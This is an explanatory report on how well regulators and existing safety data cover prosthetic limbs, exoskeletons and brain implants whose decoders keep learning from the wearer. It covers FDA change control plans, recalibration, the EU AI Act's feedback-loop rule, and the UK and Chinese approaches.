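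This is good evidence about the surgery and hardware, but weaker evidence about decoders, because the 12,203 days include all the time the electrodes were in place, not just the research sessions in which participants used them. Rubin and colleagues also describe two people whose recordings suddenly got worse or never worked properly, but did not count these problems as adverse events. A decoder that gradually became less accurate would probably not have been counted among the 68 either.

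The table separates the likely causes of the main problems in the BrainGate study, along with two losses of control in other studies.

| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two BrainGate participants had seizures four days after implantation | Surgery; both had earlier brain injuries and had missed preventive medication or not received it |
| One participant's signals failed | Broken wire connections, which the team blamed on sterilisation |
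| The same person's signals dropped again months later | Unknown; the repair may have failed, or coughing may have moved the electrodes |
| Another participant's signals dropped suddenly | Caregivers accidentally pushed the connector against a headrest |
| A woman in Utrecht lost reliable control after 7.5 years | Unknown; her team found no technical malfunction |
| The man in Willsey's study lost control of virtual fingers within an hour | A frozen decoder; retraining restored control on one of the two test days |

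The loss most clearly caused by the decoder therefore followed a decision to stop updating it, not a bad update. Some decoders fail much sooner than others once updates stop. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual*, a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis used a speech implant for three months without recalibration. That implant had caused no reported adverse events after a year.

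A user can lose a great deal without being injured, as the Utrecht case shows. According to Xing and colleagues, the woman used her implant independently at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her use declined after about year six. They note that disease progression can make such losses hard to interpret. To separate the effects of her disease from a decoder problem, her team would have needed to test old and new decoders on comparable signals over several years.

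Newer types of implant have much shorter records. Xing and colleagues describe a trial of electrodes placed inside a vein in the brain. In the first year, the four people with implants had eight mild adverse effects, such as bruising and anaemia, and all recovered without treatment. A trial of that size can identify common surgical problems, but it would probably miss a decoder error that affected one user in 20, because there is an 81% chance that none of the four people would have it.

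### Why the simple arms won

Muscle-controlled prostheses performed poorly at the 2016 Cybathlon, a public competition in which people with disabilities use assistive devices to complete everyday tasks. Meattini and colleagues report that teams with body-powered arms won both arm categories, beating some of the most advanced academic systems. A body-powered arm typically has a cable that the wearer pulls by moving the shoulder, and the winning arms could make only one kind of movement. Meattini and colleagues attribute the result to the muscle-controlled arms' frequent failures to do what their wearers intended.

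The result suggests that a predictable arm with one movement can be more useful than an unreliable arm with many. It doesn't show that learning makes an arm worse, because a cable-driven arm has no decoder to lock or update. Competition results also depend on each competitor's skill and the choice of tasks. The result is ten years old, so it is weak evidence about current controllers.

Home trials that compare adaptive and fixed control in the same people would be more useful. Wright and Lock's study, which compared two ways of recalibrating an arm controller, came close, but it had only five wearers and mainly measured how often they recalibrated. Even if none of five wearers were injured, the true share injured over the same period could be as high as 45%. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in serious injuries from 1% to 2%.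 Near misses, such as dropped objects and stumbles, are much more common, so researchers could compare them in a far smaller trial.

In Welker's case series, walking with some tuned ankle settings took more energy than walking with generic ones. The researchers could detect this only because the same people walked with both. A wearer at home usually has no earlier setting to compare with.

A device's safety record also leaves out what happens to people who stop using it. Earlier sections described unexpected movements and a lack of user input as reported reasons for abandoning prostheses. If a man stops wearing a prosthetic arm because the hand keeps opening at the wrong time, he may never be injured, so there would be no injury to report. A high abandonment rate could therefore make an unreliable device look safe, because the people having the most trouble would stop using it before it hurt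 them.

### Safety, rare use or failure to look?

Some of the good record probably reflects real safety, because the veterans' trial had a comparison group and the BrainGate researchers followed their participants for years. But these findings mainly concern supervised walking, surgery and hardware, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a prosthetic leg that retrains itself on a staircase.

Injury reports and clinical studies contain little about learning, largely because these devices are rarely used. Few devices on sale appear to update themselves from the wearer's signals, and few people have the implants most likely to need such updates. Xing and colleagues cite a review that found only 67 people with implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Even people who take an exoskeleton home may not rely on it much. In a study described by Radboudumc (2020), a Dutch hospital, people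 with complete spinal cord injuries liked using one for exercise and social contact but found it limited as an aid in daily life.

Researchers and manufacturers have also not looked hard enough for harm. Xing and colleagues cite a review of 112 studies of brain-computer interfaces for movement, only 17.9% of which assessed clinical outcomes. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration isn't a reportable event. Manufacturers' legal duties to report problems also affect what reaches the database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that reports on AI devices should cover more than conventional adverse events, because these devices can keep changing after they go on sale.

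Laboratory results suggest that failure to look for faults in a device's learning will matter more as learning devices become common. Campbell and colleagues discovered how badly self-labelling worked after an electrode shift only because they knew what each person was trying to do and froze the classifier to test it. At home, a wearer with the same problem might just conclude that the hand was working poorly that day.

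## What do regulators require of a device that keeps learning?

If a prosthetic hand gets worse after updating itself, the wearer may never learn why, so the checks that regulators require of manufacturers matter a lot. The hardest failure to catch is when the decoder learns to rely on an awkward, tiring contraction and the wearer gets used to making it, because the accuracy score stays high. Regulators wrote few of their rules with this failure in mind, but manufacturers could use some of the rules to catch it.

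### How US rules sort these devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* explains. Many class I devices need no review before sale. Most class II devices need a premarket notification, called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices usually need full approval based on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness.

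Manufacturers have generally treated computer-controlled prosthetic knees as class I devices exempt from premarket review. These include knees that adjust themselves to the wearer's walking, so the FDA may never have examined how those knees learn.

The FDA places powered leg exoskeletons in class II. It created this device category in 2014 after the maker of the ReWalk asked it to classify that exoskeleton. The order (Federal Register, 2015) lists nine risks to health, including falls, skin damage, burns and mistakes by the user. To control these risks, manufacturers must analyse software hazards, test the exoskeleton on people and train the wearer, the clinician and a companion.

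The rule doesn't specifically address a control program that changes during use. According to the text published by FindLaw, manufacturers must test manual override controls only "if present", so the rule doesn't explicitly require an override. They must also give instructions for "all available modes or states of the device", which is hard if the exoskeleton develops new behaviour after the manual is printed. The required clinical tests take place before sale, so they can't detect a habit that develops at home over the following year.

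The FDA regulates some arm controllers as skin electrodes. Ottobock's myosmart learns the wearer's muscle patterns, and wearers can recalibrate it themselves. The FDA cleared it in April 2026 as a "cutaneous electrode". The documents reproduced in Innolitics' *myosmart* (2026) include no clinical data. Ottobock compared the controller with two earlier ones and reported bench tests of its electrical safety, software and pattern recognition. The comparison table lists the pattern recognition of one earlier controller as "unknown" because the information wasn't public.

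Coapt's arm controller was cleared the same way. The 2019 clearance documents copied by Innolitics (2019) describe a calibration button in the socket and again include no clinical data. The conditions of use rule out driving and extreme sports, which limits the harm a misread signal can do. Bench tests can show that a calibration routine works as designed, but not how months of recalibrating around a poor habit affect the wearer's muscles.

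For implants, the main document is the FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), which advises on laboratory testing and the design of early and pivotal clinical trials. Digital Watch's *US Food and Drug Administration issues guidance on brain-computer interfaces* reports that the FDA also wants developers to consider, throughout the design process, how people will use the implant. A long trial could reveal joint drift only if researchers measured the wearer's effort and habits as well as the decoder's accuracy.

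### Agreeing on changes before they happen

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Filing one for every change would be impossible for a decoder that changes every day. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan exactly.

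FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to Knobbe Martens. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
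- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The manufacturer must also state whether software will make the changes automatically or people will review them first. The FDA includes automatic changes, which it also calls continuous learning, but warns that they add complexity and suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" on them. Changes can also be either global, meaning the same for every device on the market, or local, meaning different between hospitals or individual patients. An arm controller that retrained itself on its wearer's signals would make automatic, local changes.

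The FDA has given little practical guidance on this combination. Its document works through six hypothetical products, including software that analyses skin lesions and software that recommends ventilator settings. In all six, the manufacturer does the retraining, and the only local changes are for particular hospitals or clinics. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the document, officials stressed that plans are optional and particularly encouraged manufacturers that intend to make automatic or local changes to discuss them with the agency first.

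If a manufacturer breaks an authorised plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update.

### A hand that updates every night

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a prosthetic hand that retrains its decoder each night while it charges. A plan for the hand might include the following.

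| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might propose |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Automatic, local, nightly changes to the stored patterns for five grips; no new grips and no increase in maximum force |
| Data and retraining | Use the day's muscle signals, but hold back some for testing; skip the update if there are too few |
| Performance test | The new decoder must do at least as well as last night's decoder and the one the clinic approved |
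| Update procedure | Tell the wearer each morning what changed, and offer the previous version |
| Impact assessment | Consider dropped hot drinks, signals from tired muscles, and the combined effect of many small changes |

The performance test is the hardest part to get right. The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from several sites. For a prosthetic hand that adapts to one person, test data can come only from that person, often from the same arm, socket and day as the training data.

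The labels may also be wrong. For example, a prosthetic hand that learns from its own guesses might label 20 of 100 test signals "open" when the wearer meant "close" in all of them. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their reference standard, the answers they treat as correct, are independent of the device's own errors. In this case they are not, because the hand's own guesses are the reference standard.

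| | Agrees with the hand's labels | Agrees with what the wearer meant |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder that repeats the hand's mistakes | 100 | 80 |
| Decoder that reads every signal correctly | 80 | 100 |

The test would keep the worse decoder. An app could get correct labels by asking the wearer once a week to make each grip on cue. At the webinar, an ethics review board member asked whether such tests on people under an authorised plan would need the permission the FDA requires for some device studies. An official answered that it would depend on the case, but most would probably count as low-risk studies that don't need it.

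Even correct labels would not reveal that the wearer and decoder had drifted together. Suppose after three months the wearer has learned to twist the forearm hard to close the hand. On the resulting signals, the newest decoder is right 95% of the time and the clinic's original decoder only 70%. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the latest one, which helps stop small losses from adding up. Here, though, the comparison would favour the drifted decoder because the wearer's signals have changed along with it.

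The manufacturer could catch this drift by measuring how hard the muscles work for a standard grip, or by having a therapist watch the wearer every few months. The FDA asks which measures will show that the modified device is safe, and whether testing on stored data is enough or the user needs to interact with the device. But the manufacturer proposes the measures, so the plan would include such a check only if the manufacturer or an FDA reviewer had thought of the drift.

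### Has the FDA authorised a device that learns in use?

In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. Healthcare Dive reported the statement the following month.

It is unclear whether that is still true in late 2026. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a search of FDA databases that found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised change plan. The published results don't separate automatic updates from those released by people, so one of the 43 could be a device that learns during use. About a quarter of the plans didn't say how users would be notified of changes, which would be a serious omission for a prosthesis whose behaviour can change overnight.

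Paulsen's statement also depends on what "adaptive" means. Coapt said its arm controller "adapts to human users" (Demaitre, 2019, *Coapt re-engineers, upgrades control system for prosthetic arms*). In 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin system that starts from the wearer's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that person. The FDA described its algorithm as adaptive. So Paulsen must have meant something narrower, probably a trained AI model that changes itself after sale.

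### Is recalibration a modification?

Change plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Recalibration changes the patterns a controller has learned but not the routine it uses to learn them. The clearance documents for the myosmart and Coapt controllers describe recalibration as an ordinary feature, which suggests that a wearer who recalibrates is using the device as cleared, not modifying it.

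A manufacturer could make the same argument about the hand that retrains overnight. If the FDA cleared the learning routine, each night's update would be that routine operating as cleared, and the manufacturer wouldn't need a plan. However, the FDA's guidance treats automatic changes to an AI model as modifications, including changes that are continuous or specific to individual patients. On that reading, the hand needs a plan if its updates could significantly affect safety.

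The guidance doesn't draw a clear line between the two. A sensible line would depend on the evidence behind each update. The wearer knows when a recalibration is happening, makes each movement on cue and can try the result immediately. An overnight update relies on the hand's own predictions, and the wearer may discover a mistake only when picking up a cup. Coapt's practice of blending new calibration data with old falls between these cases, because the wearer starts the update but can't easily tell how much of an old habit remains in it.

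If the rules for modifications covered recalibration, a new submission would be needed every time an electrode slipped, and wearers would be stuck with controllers that no longer worked. But because the rules don't cover it, nobody has to check the combined effect of a long series of recalibrations.

### What existing closed-loop devices can teach

The FDA has more experience with devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment to control it. In its 2023 guidance on these physiologic closed-loop devices, the agency asks manufacturers to plan for sensors that fail or give misleading readings. The guidance also covers fallback modes for when automatic control can't continue safely, and human factors such as operators who trust the automation too much or lose the skill to take over.

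An exoskeleton that adjusted itself to reduce the wearer's energy use would resemble these devices. A prosthetic hand probably wouldn't qualify, because it controls a motor rather than a body function, but its manufacturer could still use the advice. The main difficulty is that the guidance often assumes a clinician is watching and can take over, whereas a wearer on a staircase has to be the patient, the operator and the backup. The guidance covers lost skill, which is part of the problem of joint drift, but its sensor checks wouldn't help if every sensor was working and the device was meeting its target.

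Adaptive deep brain stimulation is a useful precedent for setting limits on devices that adjust themselves. In February 2025, the FDA approved a Medtronic system for Parkinson's disease that reads a brain signal related to symptoms and raises or lowers stimulation in response. A clinician sets the signal thresholds and the range of stimulation. The stimulator adjusts constantly within those limits, but it doesn't learn, because the rule it follows is fixed.

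US regulators have accepted some automated insulin systems that learn from their wearer at home, in a narrow way. The Omnipod 5 uses recent insulin history to update its estimate of the wearer's insulin needs each time the wearer replaces the pump, about every three days. The iLet adjusts its meal doses according to what happened after earlier meals. Manufacturers can also get permission for later software changes to such systems. Innolitics' *AI/ML Medical Device FDA Clearances Week 52 2025* reports that an insulin controller was cleared with a plan for such changes.

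Unlike most prostheses, insulin systems can use a measurement that is closely tied to the harm that matters and doesn't depend on the wearer's opinion of the device: blood glucose. Suppose a wearer often forgets to enter meals, and the system learns to give more insulin throughout the day. Their glucose may then fall too low on a day when they eat little, but the sensor would record this and a doctor could see the pattern. A prosthetic hand has no similar measure of whether a grip was the one the wearer wanted. The insulin precedent therefore supports only narrow learning with a good independent check.

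### The European Union

Manufacturers in the EU must comply with two laws. One, the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes by risk. For all but the lowest class, an independent organisation called a notified body normally assesses the manufacturer's evidence or quality system before sale. The highest class includes implanted brain-computer interfaces and closed-loop systems that use their own diagnostic measurements to determine a patient's treatment.

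The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. Under the 2024 text, AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. A prosthesis in the lowest class, which its manufacturer certifies without a notified body, would not have to meet these requirements even if it learned every day. As with the exempt knees in the United States, the class depends mainly on what the device is for, not on whether it learns.

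For devices the Act covers, Article 15 comes closer to addressing joint drift than anything in the US rules. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A prosthetic hand that misreads a grip, causes the wearer to change that grip and then learns from the changed signal fits this description well.

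The Act also has a counterpart to the American change plan. Under Article 43, changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Other articles require logs and human oversight.

These rules could lead a manufacturer to look for joint drift, but they don't specify what to measure. The manufacturer could test for feedback loops only in recorded signals, find none, and miss gradual changes in the wearer. An assessor would need to ask for tests with people over several months.

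Manufacturers don't yet have to meet these requirements for medical devices. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, but under the original text, the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products would start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules wouldn't apply to them directly. That change would weaken the only provision that explicitly covers feedback loops, unless lawmakers add an equivalent to the medical device rules.

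### The United Kingdom and China

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator jointly published five principles for change plans in 2023. The plans should be focused, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life.

In June 2025, Great Britain strengthened its rules for monitoring devices after sale. The rules apply to every class of device, including low-risk prostheses that nobody outside the company reviewed before sale. Monitoring could reveal a bad habit that a device had learned, if manufacturers collected information on effort, pain and abandoned devices. Manufacturers that relied on complaints would miss wearers who had adapted to the fault or blamed themselves for it.

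China takes a stricter approach. In its 2022 guideline on AI medical devices, the Chinese regulator tells manufacturers to keep self-learning functions out of clinical use, partly because a user who retrains a device becomes one of its developers and may share responsibility for it. Sharing responsibility may make sense for a hospital with its own engineers, but it would be unfair to a wearer whose prosthesis had learned from their tired muscles without their consent.

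Turning off learning keeps the decoder from drifting, but the wearer can still develop a bad habit while adapting to a locked decoder. The rule also makes it more important to do deliberate recalibration sessions well, especially for implants.

### What technical standards add

Technical standards fill in some of the detail that laws leave out. Ottobock's application for the myosmart cites ISO 14971 for managing risks, IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining software, and IEC 62366-1 for usability. These standards mostly describe how a company should work, so they don't specify how well a learned grip must perform. The FDA's guidance on change plans also cites a report by a US standards organisation that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning.

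Other standards differ by type of device. IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, including their fallback modes. IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots used for rehabilitation or to compensate for an impairment, which includes many exoskeletons, but it excludes external prosthetic limbs. Those fall under ISO 22523, which mainly covers strength, materials and other physical properties. A robotic leg brace and a prosthetic leg could therefore use the same learning algorithm but face different tests.

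The usability standard may be the easiest to adapt to joint drift, because it already has manufacturers watch representative users. Usability tests are usually short, so they can catch a confusing button but often miss a habit that takes months to form. A manufacturer could repeat the test with the same wearers after three months at home, using both the current decoder and the original one, and record how hard their muscles worked with each.
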